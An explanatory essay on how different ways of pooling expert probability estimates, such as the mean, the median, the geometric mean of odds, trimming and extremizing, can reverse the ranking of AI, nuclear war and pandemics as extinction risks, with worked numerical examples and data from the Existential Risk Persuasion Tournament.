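# Does the way expert estimates are pooled change whether AI, nuclear war or pandemics ranks as the likeliest catastrophe?

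## The estimates being compared and why they need pooling

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk try to estimate how likely it is that some event will kill a large share of humanity, or all of it. They most often compare nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, and advanced artificial intelligence. An estimate is usually a probability with an end year, such as a 1% chance of human extinction from nuclear war by 2100.

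Such estimates often differ from person to person by factors of thousands. Ranking the hazards therefore requires combining the estimates for each one into a single number, using a pooling rule (also called an aggregation method). The usual candidates are the arithmetic mean of the probabilities (the ordinary average), the median (the middle estimate) and the geometric mean of odds (an average on a logarithmic scale). The same set of estimates can give 8% under one rule and 1% under another, so the choice of rule might also change which hazard ranks first.

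### What a probability of extinction means

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They began by distinguishing frequentist probability, which reflects how often something happens over many repetitions, from Bayesian probability, which is a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in.

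The probabilities of some natural hazards come fairly close to the frequentist notion. Astronomers have worked out the trajectories of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, which lets them bound the chance that one hits Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh in the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*. No comparable record exists for a nuclear war or an AI system that kills everyone, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* notes that the worst cases have no past events to count. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that some of the relevant events are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and many scenarios involve several interacting disasters, which makes it hard to put a number on them.

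Estimates can differ widely even when they use the same model. Beard and colleagues describe two attempts to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work that modifies influenza viruses. Both used a simple model that multiplies the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that biosecurity then fails. One estimate was more than ten million times the other.

The figures for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens are judgements, and they can't be checked against outcomes the way a weather forecaster's record can. Humanity's survival to 2100 would fit a forecast of 0.01% and a forecast of 10% almost equally well, and if humanity is gone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, write that feedback on accuracy in this field is slow and that proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

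When ten people read the same thermometer, their errors scatter around the true temperature, so averaging the readings is an obvious way to get closer to it. When ten people estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, much of the spread comes from different beliefs about how the world works, and it is much less clear what their average estimate represents.

The event also needs a definition, and the one with the most data behind it comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the XPT, *extinction* means that fewer than 5,000 humans are left alive, and *catastrophe* means that more than 10% of humans, about 800 million people today, die within five years. The 1918 influenza, which ÓhÉigeartaigh says killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, would not have counted as a catastrophe. A looser term, *existential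 catastrophe*, covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

A probability with an end year is cumulative, so it covers the whole period up to that date. A consistent forecaster's probability for 2100 can't be lower than her probability for 2050, but her probabilities for two hazards may grow at very different rates between those years.

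### Where the estimates come from

The XPT is the richest source, because the same people answered questions about several hazards under the same definitions. From June to October 2022, 169 forecasters took part in four stages, working first alone and then in teams that debated the estimates and wrote up their reasons. Some were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Others were superforecasters, who had been highly accurate on short-term questions in earlier tournaments. In an account co-written with the institute, Hadshar reports answers on AI extinction from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts.

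The institute could not check forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, so it rewarded long-run forecasts by *reciprocal scoring*, in which each participant also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say and earned more for predicting it well. The institute's funders worried that public discussion of engineered pathogens might be dangerous, so the institute left questions about them out of the main tournament and asked those questions in a one-off survey afterwards. The XPT's pathogen figures therefore rest on less deliberation than its figures for AI and nuclear war.

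Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people but cover only one hazard. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on how the question was framed, gave at least a 10% probability to advanced AI causing extinction or something equally bad. An earlier survey, from 2017, gave a figure of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run impact from high-level machine intelligence. That question set no end year and assumed that such machines would exist. To rank AI against nuclear war with surveys like these, an analyst has to take the nuclear figure from different people who answered a different question.

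Surveys at risk conferences cover several hazards, but their samples are small and self-selected. In what they describe as an informal survey, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*) asked participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Aird's (2020) public database lists the median estimates for extinction as 5% from superintelligent AI, 2% from the single biggest engineered pandemic and 1% from nuclear wars. Weapons built with molecular nanotechnology also got 5%, which suggests how much the concerns of the time shape these lists.

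Forecasting platforms, websites where anyone can register and enter a probability, collect forecasts from larger and more mixed crowds. One of them, Metaculus, asked whether there would be zero living humans on 1 January 2100. In July 2019, according to Aird, the median answer was 1% and the mean was 8%, a difference due only to the pooling rule.

Some estimates come from a single author. The best known of these authors is the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the probability of existential catastrophe over the following century at about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Ord says he means these figures to show only the right order of magnitude. Because they are one person's estimates, no pooling rule could change his ranking, but the ranking also has only his authority behind it. James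 Fodor, responding to Ord the same year, put the probability of extinction from engineered pandemics over the next 100 years at 0.0002%, more than ten thousand times lower than Ord's figure. Ord's event is somewhat broader, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Fodor added that nobody should take his own estimates very seriously.

Aird also points out that the estimates are unlikely to be independent, since many of the estimators had seen each other's numbers or talked at length. This applies to nearly all of these sources. Ten similar answers from colleagues who have talked to each other carry less information than ten from people who haven't.

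### Odds, log-odds and the size of the disagreement

Percentages are a poor tool for numbers like these, and one of the main pooling rules uses odds instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1−p), so a probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1:9. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds recovers the probability, which here is (1/9)/(10/9) = 0.1. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, here to base ten, so adding one to the log-odds multiplies the odds by ten.

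| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1:9 | −0.95 |
| 0.1% | 1:999 | −3.00 |
| 0.0001% | 1:999,999 | −6.00 |

For small probabilities, the odds and the probability are nearly equal (0.1% is 0.001 as a probability and 0.001001 as odds), so the base-10 log-odds are roughly the power of ten, about −3 for 0.1%. The scale is symmetric, so 99.9% has odds of 999:1 and log-odds of about +3. A probability of exactly zero has no log-odds, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Some XPT participants did answer zero, so anyone who averages log-odds has to decide how to handle those answers.

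The XPT answers are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale because a linear scale hides differences between small probabilities. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, which is less than four millimetres from the left end of a one-metre line running from 0% to 100%. Half of the 88 superforecasters fall within those four millimetres, so they seem to agree that the risk is about nil, even though their estimates differ. An estimate of one in a thousand is a million times larger than one in a billion, but the two are only about a millimetre apart on the line.

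The estimates differ widely on a logarithmic scale. The highest superforecaster estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, the same ratio as between a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in a trillion chance. The institute had picked these forecasters for their skill with probabilities.

People may not mean their smallest estimates so precisely. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a companion survey of the general public. When respondents answered in percentages, their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of very unlikely events, it was 1 in 30 million. An employee of the institute replied that tournament participants were probably less susceptible, because most of the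 experts already had settled views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That seems plausible, but it was a guess, and an effect a thousand times weaker would still be large compared with the gaps between hazards.

### Why someone has to choose a rule, and what else moves a ranking

Pooling would be unnecessary if discussion had resolved the disagreement or a track record showed whom to believe, but neither has happened so far. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, with prizes for persuading others, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved, and the two groups had done about equally well on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's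 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, so accuracy on these questions gives no reason to believe a forecaster who says 0.0001% over one who says 20%, or the reverse.

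The same piece still gives a good reason to pool, because on the short-term questions the median of all forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual by roughly one standard deviation. This offers little support for using the median on extinction questions, where the answers spread over many more orders of magnitude and no outcomes are known yet. But it does suggest that relying on one person's estimate is a bad idea.

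Beard and colleagues argue that work on reducing these risks has to set priorities, and that this requires numbers. A *rank reversal* occurs when two pooling rules, applied to the same estimates, put different hazards first. For example, the mean might put AI first while the median puts nuclear war first. The ranking then depends partly on the pooling rule, and a reader who sees only the ranking can't tell that it does.

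Many changes in ranking, however, have nothing to do with the pooling rule, as some XPT medians show (all as reported by Hadshar). The ranking can change with the definition of the event. Superforecasters put AI ahead of nuclear war for extinction by 2100, at 0.38% against 0.074%, but nuclear war ahead of AI for catastrophe by 2100, at 4% against 2.13%. It can also change with the end year, since the same superforecasters rated nuclear war ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030. The choice of respondents matters a lot too. The AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, more than five times the superforecasters' figure, while the superforecasters' own figures for nuclear war and AI differed by less than a factor of two.

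These effects are easy to confuse with the effect of the pooling rule because published comparisons often change several things at once. Ord and the XPT superforecasters both put AI above nuclear war, Ord by a factor of about 100 and the superforecasters by about five. But Ord's estimates cover a broader event than extinction and a century that runs to 2120, and they are one person's opinion, while the XPT figures are medians of 88 forecasters. The difference between the two factors therefore can't be attributed to the use of a median. Isolating the effect of the pooling rule requires applying two rules to the same people's answers about the same event and end year.

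## How each pooling rule treats widely spread estimates

Suppose five people estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 20%, 5%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%. The highest of these made-up estimates is 200,000 times the lowest, which is a narrow spread compared with the superforecasters' answers in the XPT.

### The three main rules, step by step

To get the arithmetic mean, add the probabilities and divide by how many there are:

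mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The five answers add up to 25.1101%, so their mean is 5.0%. The 20% answer makes up about four fifths of the total, and the two highest answers together make up 99.6%. If the other three people had all answered zero, the mean would still be 5.0%.

The median of the five answers is 0.1%. When the number of answers is even, analysts usually take the arithmetic mean of the middle two.

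The geometric mean of odds is found by converting each of the n probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the n-th root and converting the result back to a probability. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives the same result and is easier to do by hand.

| Estimate | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | −0.602 |
| 5% | 0.0526 | −1.279 |
| 0.1% | 0.001001 | −3.000 |
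| 0.01% | 0.00010001 | −4.000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | −6.000 |

The log-odds add up to −14.88, so their average is −2.976. Raising ten to that power gives odds of 0.001057, or a probability of about 0.11%.

The mean is therefore about 50 times the median or the geometric mean of odds. The latter two nearly agree only because the answers above and below the median, 0.1%, happen to be almost equally far from it in total on the log-odds scale. The distances of the two higher answers add up to 4.1 units, and those of the two lower answers add up to 4.0. In a lopsided set, the two rules can give clearly different results.

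The formula also allows unequal weights. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden call the rule logarithmic pooling and raise each person's probability to the power of a weight, with the weights adding up to one. Equal weights of 1/n give the ordinary version. The arithmetic mean can also be weighted, by multiplying each probability by its weight before adding.

### Changing one answer at a time

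Changing a single answer and leaving the other four alone shows what each rule depends on.

| Change to the set | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| Lowest answer cut a thousandfold, to 0.0000001% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 20% replaced by 2% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 20% replaced by 90% | 19.0% | 0.1% | 0.22% |
| Person who said 0.0001% leaves | 6.3% | 2.55% | 0.60% |

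Dividing the lowest of the five estimates by 1,000 lowers the mean by 0.00002 of a percentage point, because that estimate added almost nothing to the sum. The same change cuts the geometric mean of odds to about a quarter of its former value, because dividing one of five people's odds by 1,000 divides the pooled odds by the fifth root of 1,000, about 4.

With the geometric mean of odds, a tenfold cut in any one person's odds lowers the pooled odds by the same 37%, whether that person began at 20% or at 0.0001%. (Replacing 20% with 2% is a slightly bigger change, because it cuts the odds by a factor of about 12, from 0.25 to 0.0204.) The arithmetic mean falls a lot when the highest estimate is cut tenfold but hardly changes when the lowest is.

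Neyman and Roughgarden point out that if one expert gives an outcome a very low probability, the logarithmic pool will be low too, even if the other experts' estimates are not. In their example, the logarithmic pool of 0.1% and 50% is about 3%, while the arithmetic mean is about 25%.

The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* presents the same fact as a concern about unreliable people. Probabilities run from 0 to 1 while log-odds have no limits, so in a large group a single source can move the average log-odds by any amount but can't move the average probability very far. This is right about absolute changes, since one person among n can shift the mean by at most 1/n. But when all the hazards have pooled probabilities below 1%, ratios matter more than percentage points, and one extreme estimate can change the mean by a larger factor than it changes the geometric mean of odds. Suppose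 that among 88 people, the number of superforecasters who answered the XPT's question on AI extinction, 87 say 0.1% and one says 99%. The mean is then 1.2%, twelve times what it would be if all 88 had said 0.1%, while the geometric mean of odds rises by only about 14%.

A single very low answer can do the opposite, but in a group this size it has to be extremely low to have much effect. If one of the 88 said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds would fall by about 8%. To cut the mean tenfold, that person would have to lower her odds by a factor of 10^88.

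A commenter on the same post gives an example in which the mean fails. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which would make lottery tickets an excellent investment. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. Another commenter replies with a case where the lone high estimate is correct because only that person had looked up the relevant facts, and concludes that the estimates alone aren't enough to tell which situation applies.

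The median didn't move in the first three changes, and it wouldn't have moved if the 5% had been 99% or the 0.01% had been one in a trillion, because it depends only on which answer is in the middle. It is therefore stable when one person changes her answer without crossing the middle, but it can jump when somebody joins or leaves. When the person who said 0.0001% leaves, the two middle answers are 0.1% and 5%, and the median rises about 25-fold to 2.55%. Because the gap between those two answers is wide, the median depends heavily on which side of it has more people. With an even number of answers, it also depends on how the two middle ones are averaged. Averaging them as log-odds would give 0.72% instead of 2.55%.

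### Multiplying probabilities instead of odds

Some analysts take the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). For the five AI answers this is exactly 0.1%. The same five people put the chance that extinction does *not* happen at 80%, 95%, 99.9%, 99.99% and 99.9999%, and the geometric mean of these is 94.6%. The two pooled figures add up to 94.7%, but they should add up to 100% because one of the two outcomes has to happen. Hickman and Jacobs (2023) warn about this in a note on the geometric mean function in *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts*, the manual for the Forecasting Research Institute's pooling software.

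Rescaling corrects this. If G is the geometric mean of the probabilities and H is the geometric mean of their complements, the rescaled probability is G/(G+H), which here is 0.001/0.9474, or 0.106%. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds always gives the same result, because G/H is that mean. For very small probabilities, H is close to one, so the unscaled G is only slightly too low. The error is larger at higher probabilities.

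Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, add that the rescaled rule is meaningful only for a specified list of mutually exclusive outcomes that covers every possibility. The way an analyst divides up the possibilities can therefore change the answer. In another example from Neyman and Roughgarden, one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and a second expert gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Rescaling over all three outcomes gives the first outcome 2.7%. If the analyst had asked only whether the first outcome would happen, yes or no, the pooled probability would be 2.0%. The arithmetic mean is 25% either way. Under the rescaled rule, an analyst who pools answers to "AI extinction, yes or no" can therefore get a different figure for AI than one who pools a full list of causes of extinction, even with the same respondents.

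### Trimming and winsorising

*Trimming* means removing a fixed share of the answers from each end and averaging the rest. Removing the top and bottom fifth of the invented set leaves 5%, 0.1% and 0.01%, whose mean is 1.7%. Removing the top and bottom two fifths leaves only the median. A trimmed mean is thus a compromise between the mean and the median, and the share removed determines which method it more closely resembles.

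*Winsorising* keeps everybody in the sample but replaces the extreme answers with less extreme ones, usually the nearest answers that trimming would have kept. Here 20% becomes 5% and 0.0001% becomes 0.01%, giving 5%, 5%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.01%. The mean of this set is 2.0%, and its geometric mean of odds is 0.19%. The winsorised mean is less than half the ordinary mean, but the two 5% answers still supply nearly all of it. Trimming and winsorising both limit how much one person can affect the result, but the mean of widely spread probabilities still depends mostly on the highest ones.

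Hickman and Jacobs include two less familiar kinds of trimming. One, the *highest-density trimmed mean*, averages the answers inside the shortest interval that contains a given share of them. If four of the five invented answers are kept, that interval runs from 0.0001% to 5%, so the 20% answer is dropped and the mean is 1.3%. If three are kept, it runs from 0.0001% to 0.1%, and the mean falls to 0.04%. Tiny probabilities lie close together on an ordinary percentage scale, so for a set like this one the procedure removes only the highest answers.

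Their "softened" mean has the opposite effect here. It trims only the highest answers when the mean is above 50% and only the lowest when it is below. For a rare event it therefore removes the most sceptical answers, and dropping the lowest of the five here raises the mean to 6.3%. According to the manual, softening goes against the usual wisdom but performs well when some of the crowd are overconfident. A trimmed mean of the AI set could therefore be 1.3%, 1.7% or 6.3%, depending on whether a fifth of the answers is cut from the top, from both ends or from the bottom.

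### Extremizing

Trimming and winsorising pull extreme answers in or remove them. *Extremizing* goes the other way, by moving the pooled figure outward. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) defines the term: one probability extremizes another if it is closer to zero when the original is at most one half, and closer to one when the original is at least one half. The usual method is to raise the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

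extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, make a probability p more extreme by transforming it to p^a / (p^a + (1−p)^a), with a > 1. They show that this is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a.

Baron and colleagues' main reason for making pooled forecasts more extreme is that forecasters know they lack information. Someone whose evidence points strongly one way may still say 60%, because other people might know things that point the other way. If many forecasters say 60% based on different evidence, someone with all their evidence could justifiably be much more confident. Baron and colleagues model this caution as multiplying the log-odds by a number c below 1, so multiplying by a = 1/c undoes it. They also describe an effect that applies to the mean but not the median. If the right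 answer is 99%, errors can raise an answer by at most one percentage point but can lower it by much more, so the mean of many noisy answers ends up too close to 50%. For rare events, the same effect makes the mean too high.

Extremizing greatly reduces small probabilities. Baron and colleagues illustrate their formula with an exponent of a = 2.5. That exponent lowers the arithmetic mean of the invented AI set from 5.0% to 0.064%, below the set's plain geometric mean of odds.

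The exponent therefore needs some justification. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derive a one-parameter formula from a model of how experts estimate probabilities, and use data from more than 1,300 experts. Baron and colleagues found that exponents above 1 improved forecasts of international events, but they later found cases where the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the individual judgements were much too extreme. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) criticizes such methods for starting with an average based on the wrong model and then correcting the bias ad hoc. It also offers a more general defence of extremizing. In its model, pushing an average very similar to the average of log-odds slightly outward is more likely to improve it than to make it worse, though extremizing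 doesn't always help.

There is one way to choose the exponent without past data. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, studied how well a pooling method can do when an adversary decides what each expert knows. In general no method can guarantee anything useful, but they prove a guarantee for cases where the experts' information overlaps in a particular way. Hickman and Jacobs's software takes its exponent from that work:

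d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

For one person, d is 1, so the estimate doesn't change. For two people d is 1.29, for five it is 1.53, and for very large groups it approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73. For the five invented answers, multiplying the average log-odds of −2.976 by 1.53 gives −4.55, which lowers the pooled probability from 0.11% to 0.0028%.

Extremizing matters less for ranking hazards than these figures suggest. If an analyst pools the estimates for two hazards by the same rule and extremizes both results with the same exponent, their order can't change, because the larger probability stays larger when both are raised to the same power. The ratio between them does change. When both probabilities are small, an exponent of 1.53 turns a hazard that was ten times as likely as another into one about 34 times as likely.

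This no longer holds if the analyst measures "outward" from somewhere other than 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example of why one might do that. Two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%, and whether their combined probability should be higher or lower than 25% depends on where they started. If they both started from 50%, each has evidence that divides the odds by three, so the evidence together divides them by nine, and the combined probability is 10%. If they both started from 10%, each has evidence that multiplies the odds by three, and the combined probability is 50%.

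Raising odds to a power assumes the 50% starting point, which is a strange assumption about human extinction. One can build in a different one by choosing a baseline with log-odds b and computing:

pooled log-odds = b + d × (average log-odds − b)

With d = 1.53 and a baseline of 1%, the invented AI set pools to 0.03%. With a baseline of 0.01%, it pools to 0.37%, which is higher than before extremizing. If an analyst gave AI and nuclear war different baselines, that choice could cause extremizing to reverse their order.

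### Answers of exactly zero

Suppose the most sceptical of the five people had answered 0% instead of 0.0001%. The mean would still be 5.0% and the median 0.1%, but the geometric mean of odds would be zero whatever the other four people answered below 100%, because odds of zero make the whole product zero. If another person had answered 100%, there would be no result, since the product would be zero times infinity. Pettigrew and Weisberg state more generally that the geometric pool of two people's probabilities exists only if there is at least one outcome to which both give a probability above zero.

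Taken literally, an answer of 0% means that no evidence could change the person's mind. Hardly any survey respondents who enter zero mean that, and most probably mean something like "too small to bother with". Baron and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the probabilities before transforming them, and they list this as an advantage of that order. An analyst who averages log-odds has to decide how to handle the zeros, and the options give quite different results.

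| What the analyst does with the zero | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Drops the person | 6.3% | 2.55% | 0.60% |
| Replaces it with the 5th percentile of the non-zero answers | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.31% |
| Replaces it with one in a billion | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Replaces it with one in a trillion | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.007% |

When Hickman and Jacobs's software calculates the geometric mean of odds, it replaces zeros by default with the 5th percentile of the non-zero answers. In this small set, interpolating between the two lowest non-zero answers gives a 5th percentile of 0.0235%, so the person who said zero counts as more worried than the person who said 0.01%. In a larger sample, about one in twenty of the people who gave a non-zero answer would count as more sceptical than someone who said there was no risk.

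Dropping respondents who answer zero raises the pooled figure under every rule, because it removes the most sceptical people and keeps the most worried. It affects the median more than any other treatment in the table does. If more people answer zero for one hazard than for another, dropping the zeros also raises the first hazard relative to the second. In practice, "the geometric mean of odds" can mean several rules, one for each way of handling zeros, so two analysts who both say they used it may get results that differ severalfold from the same data.

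### Annual risks and century totals

Analysts often convert a probability for a whole period into an annual risk so that they can compare estimates with different end years. If P is the probability over T years and the risk is the same each year, the annual risk is

annual risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 20% risk over 100 years is 0.223% a year. This is slightly more than a hundredth of 20% because the risk in later years applies only if humanity has survived the earlier ones.

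Suppose the five invented answers cover 100 years. Averaging them directly gives 5.0%. Converting each to an annual risk, averaging those and then compounding the average over 100 years gives 5.4%. The difference grows quickly once somebody gives a high probability. If the 20% answer had been 90%, direct averaging would give 19% and averaging annual risks would give 37%. With two people who say 1% and 99%, direct averaging gives 50% and averaging annual risks gives about 90%.

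The order of the steps matters because averaging annual risks is nearly the same as taking the geometric mean of the survival probabilities. For the original five answers, that geometric mean is 94.6% (H above), which corresponds to a risk of 5.4%. One very low survival probability lowers a geometric mean sharply, so the most worried person has even more influence than in the ordinary mean.

Both figures are arithmetically correct, but the route through annual risks can mislead if one treats the averaged annual risk as constant. For the two people, the averaged risk of 2.3% a year is a fair figure for the first year, if one thinks each of them is equally likely to be right. After fifty years without a catastrophe, the pessimist's view would look much less plausible, because she gave a 10% chance of getting that far and the optimist gave 99.5%. Weighting the two views accordingly gives a risk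 of 0.42% for the next year. Compounding 2.3% for a hundred years leaves out this change in weights, so the total comes out far too high.

The median is the same whether estimates are converted to annual risks before or after pooling, provided the number of answers is odd, because the conversion keeps the answers in the same order. The geometric mean of odds changes slightly, from 0.106% to 0.103% for the original set. The arithmetic mean can change how hazards compare if respondents give near-certain answers for one hazard and no such answers for another, because converting to annual risks before averaging raises the first hazard's mean by more.

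## When two rules rank the same hazards differently

Suppose the same five people also estimate the probability that nuclear war causes human extinction by 2100 and answer 1%, 0.5%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%. These made-up answers span a factor of ten, while their AI answers (20%, 5%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%) span a factor of 200,000.

| Rule | AI | Nuclear war | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.0% | 0.42% | AI |
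| Median | 0.1% | 0.3% | Nuclear war |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.11% | 0.31% | Nuclear war |

The mean of the estimates puts AI at twelve times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but the other two rules put it at about a third as likely.

### When no rule can reverse the ranking

Sorting each set from highest to lowest shows where the disagreement comes from.

| Position | AI | Nuclear war | Higher |
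|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 20% | 1% | AI |
| Second | 5% | 0.5% | AI |
| Third | 0.1% | 0.3% | Nuclear war |
| Fourth | 0.01% | 0.2% | Nuclear war |
| Lowest | 0.0001% | 0.1% | Nuclear war |

Plotted as curves, the two sorted sets cross between the second and third positions. Without a crossing, the rules could not have disagreed. More exactly, suppose the two sets have equally many answers and, for every k, the k-th highest AI answer is at least as high as the k-th highest nuclear answer. Then AI ranks at least as high as nuclear war under every rule whose result doesn't depend on who gave which answer and never falls when an answer rises.

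The proof is to sort both sets of answers from highest to lowest, then raise the highest nuclear answer to match the highest AI answer, the second highest to match the second highest AI answer, and so on down the list. The pooled figure can't fall at any step, and the last step turns the nuclear list into the AI list, so the pooled figure for AI is at least as high as the one for nuclear war. Sorting the answers doesn't change either pooled figure, because the rule ignores who gave each answer.

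The converse also holds. If the nuclear answer is higher at even one position, say the third, then the rule "take the third-highest answer" meets both requirements and puts nuclear war first. Saposnik (1981), in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, proved both directions for comparisons of incomes. He also showed that the same condition applies to the narrower class of rules that average some increasing function of each person's figure. That class includes the arithmetic mean, which averages the probabilities, and the geometric mean of odds, which averages the log-odds. When the curves cross, some average of this kind puts AI first and another puts nuclear war first.

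The condition can hold even when people disagree. Saposnik gives a two-person example that applies directly here. One person estimates 5% for AI and 2% for nuclear war, and the other estimates 3% and 4%. The higher estimate for AI exceeds the higher one for nuclear war (5% against 4%), and the lower estimate for AI exceeds the lower one for nuclear war (3% against 2%). Every rule of this kind therefore ranks AI first, although the second person thinks nuclear war is likelier. If everyone rates AI at least as high as nuclear war, the condition always holds.

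A crossing makes a reversal possible, but the three usual rules may still agree. If the middle AI answer were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the median would rank AI first, as the mean already does, but the geometric mean of odds would still rank nuclear war (0.31%) above AI (0.15%). If the lowest AI answer also rose to 0.05%, all three rules would rank AI first, even though the estimates for nuclear war would still be higher at the two lowest positions. The curves for AI and nuclear extinction in the XPT also cross near the bottom.

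The mean and the geometric mean of odds both compare the area between the two curves where AI is higher with the area where nuclear war is higher, but the mean uses a percentage scale and the geometric mean of odds uses a log-odds scale. On the percentage scale, the top two positions contribute 23.5 points in favour of AI and the bottom three contribute 0.49 points against it, so the mean ranks AI higher. On the log-odds scale, the top two contribute 2.4 units in favour of AI and the bottom three contribute 4.8 against it, so the geometric mean of odds ranks nuclear war higher. The median depends only on which curve is higher in the middle.

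When different numbers of people answer the two questions, we compare shares of respondents instead of positions. The condition becomes that, for any probability, the share of AI answers above it is at least as large as the share of nuclear answers above it. Statisticians call this *first-order stochastic dominance*. When it holds, nuclear war can't rank above AI under any rule that also gives the same result when every answer appears twice, as the three main rules do.

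Some procedures in use break the requirement that the pooled estimate never falls when an answer rises. For example, some analysts replace zeros with the 5th percentile of the other answers. Under this method, if the most sceptical of the five people raises her AI answer from 0% to 0.0001%, the geometric mean of odds drops from 0.31% to 0.11%. If the analyst leaves zeros out instead, it drops from 0.60% to 0.11%. A hazard can therefore rank below another even if its answers are at least as high at every position.

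The highest-density trimmed mean has a similar defect. If the answers are 0.1%, 1.1% and 2.0%, and the rule keeps the two that are closest together, it averages the upper two and gives 1.55%. If the 2.0% rises to 2.2%, the lower two become the closest pair, and the result falls to 0.6%.

### How much a wider spread can do

In the invented example, the hazard with the wider spread of answers has the higher mean but the lower median. If the answers are *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, a formula shows how large this effect can be.

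Spread on a logarithmic scale raises the mean because steps up add more than steps down take away. If one person is ten times above the median and another is ten times below it, their average is 5.05 times the median. For a lognormal set with σ as the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, the total effect is

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

It is easier to work in powers of ten. If s is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms, then σ is 2.303 × s, and the formula becomes

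mean = median × 10^(1.15 s²)

The exponent contains the square of s, so the multiplier grows very quickly.

| s (powers of ten) | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 390 |
| 2.0 | 40,000 |

The mean therefore puts AI first whenever

log₁₀(nuclear median / AI median) < 1.15 (s_A² − s_N²)

where s_A and s_N are the spreads of the AI and nuclear answers. With s_A = 1.5 and s_N = 1.0, the right-hand side is 1.15 × 1.25, or 1.44, and 10^1.44 is about 27. The AI median can be up to 27 times lower than the nuclear one and AI will still have the higher mean. In a lognormal set the geometric mean equals the median, so both of those rules would put nuclear war first.

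Seth and Yalonetzky (2014) prove in *Stochastic dominance with parametric distributions* that one lognormal distribution leads another at every position only if its median is higher and the two have the same log-spread. Two real sets of estimates will hardly ever have identical spreads, so if both are roughly lognormal, their curves cross. The crossing can be far from the middle. If the AI median is five times lower and the spreads are again 1.5 and 1.0, nuclear war is higher at 92% of the positions and AI is higher only in the top 8%.

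The averages of p^t used in the proof, where each answer p is raised to some power t, also define a family of pooling rules. Each rule takes the t-th root of the average. For a lognormal set with spread s, the result is the median times 10^(1.15 t s²). Setting t = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and letting t shrink to zero gives the geometric mean. When t is negative, a wider spread lowers the pooled estimate. If the spread is 1.5 for AI and 1.0 for nuclear war, and the AI median is ten times lower, the two hazards tie at t = 0.69. Any smaller t puts nuclear war first, whereas the arithmetic mean puts AI first.

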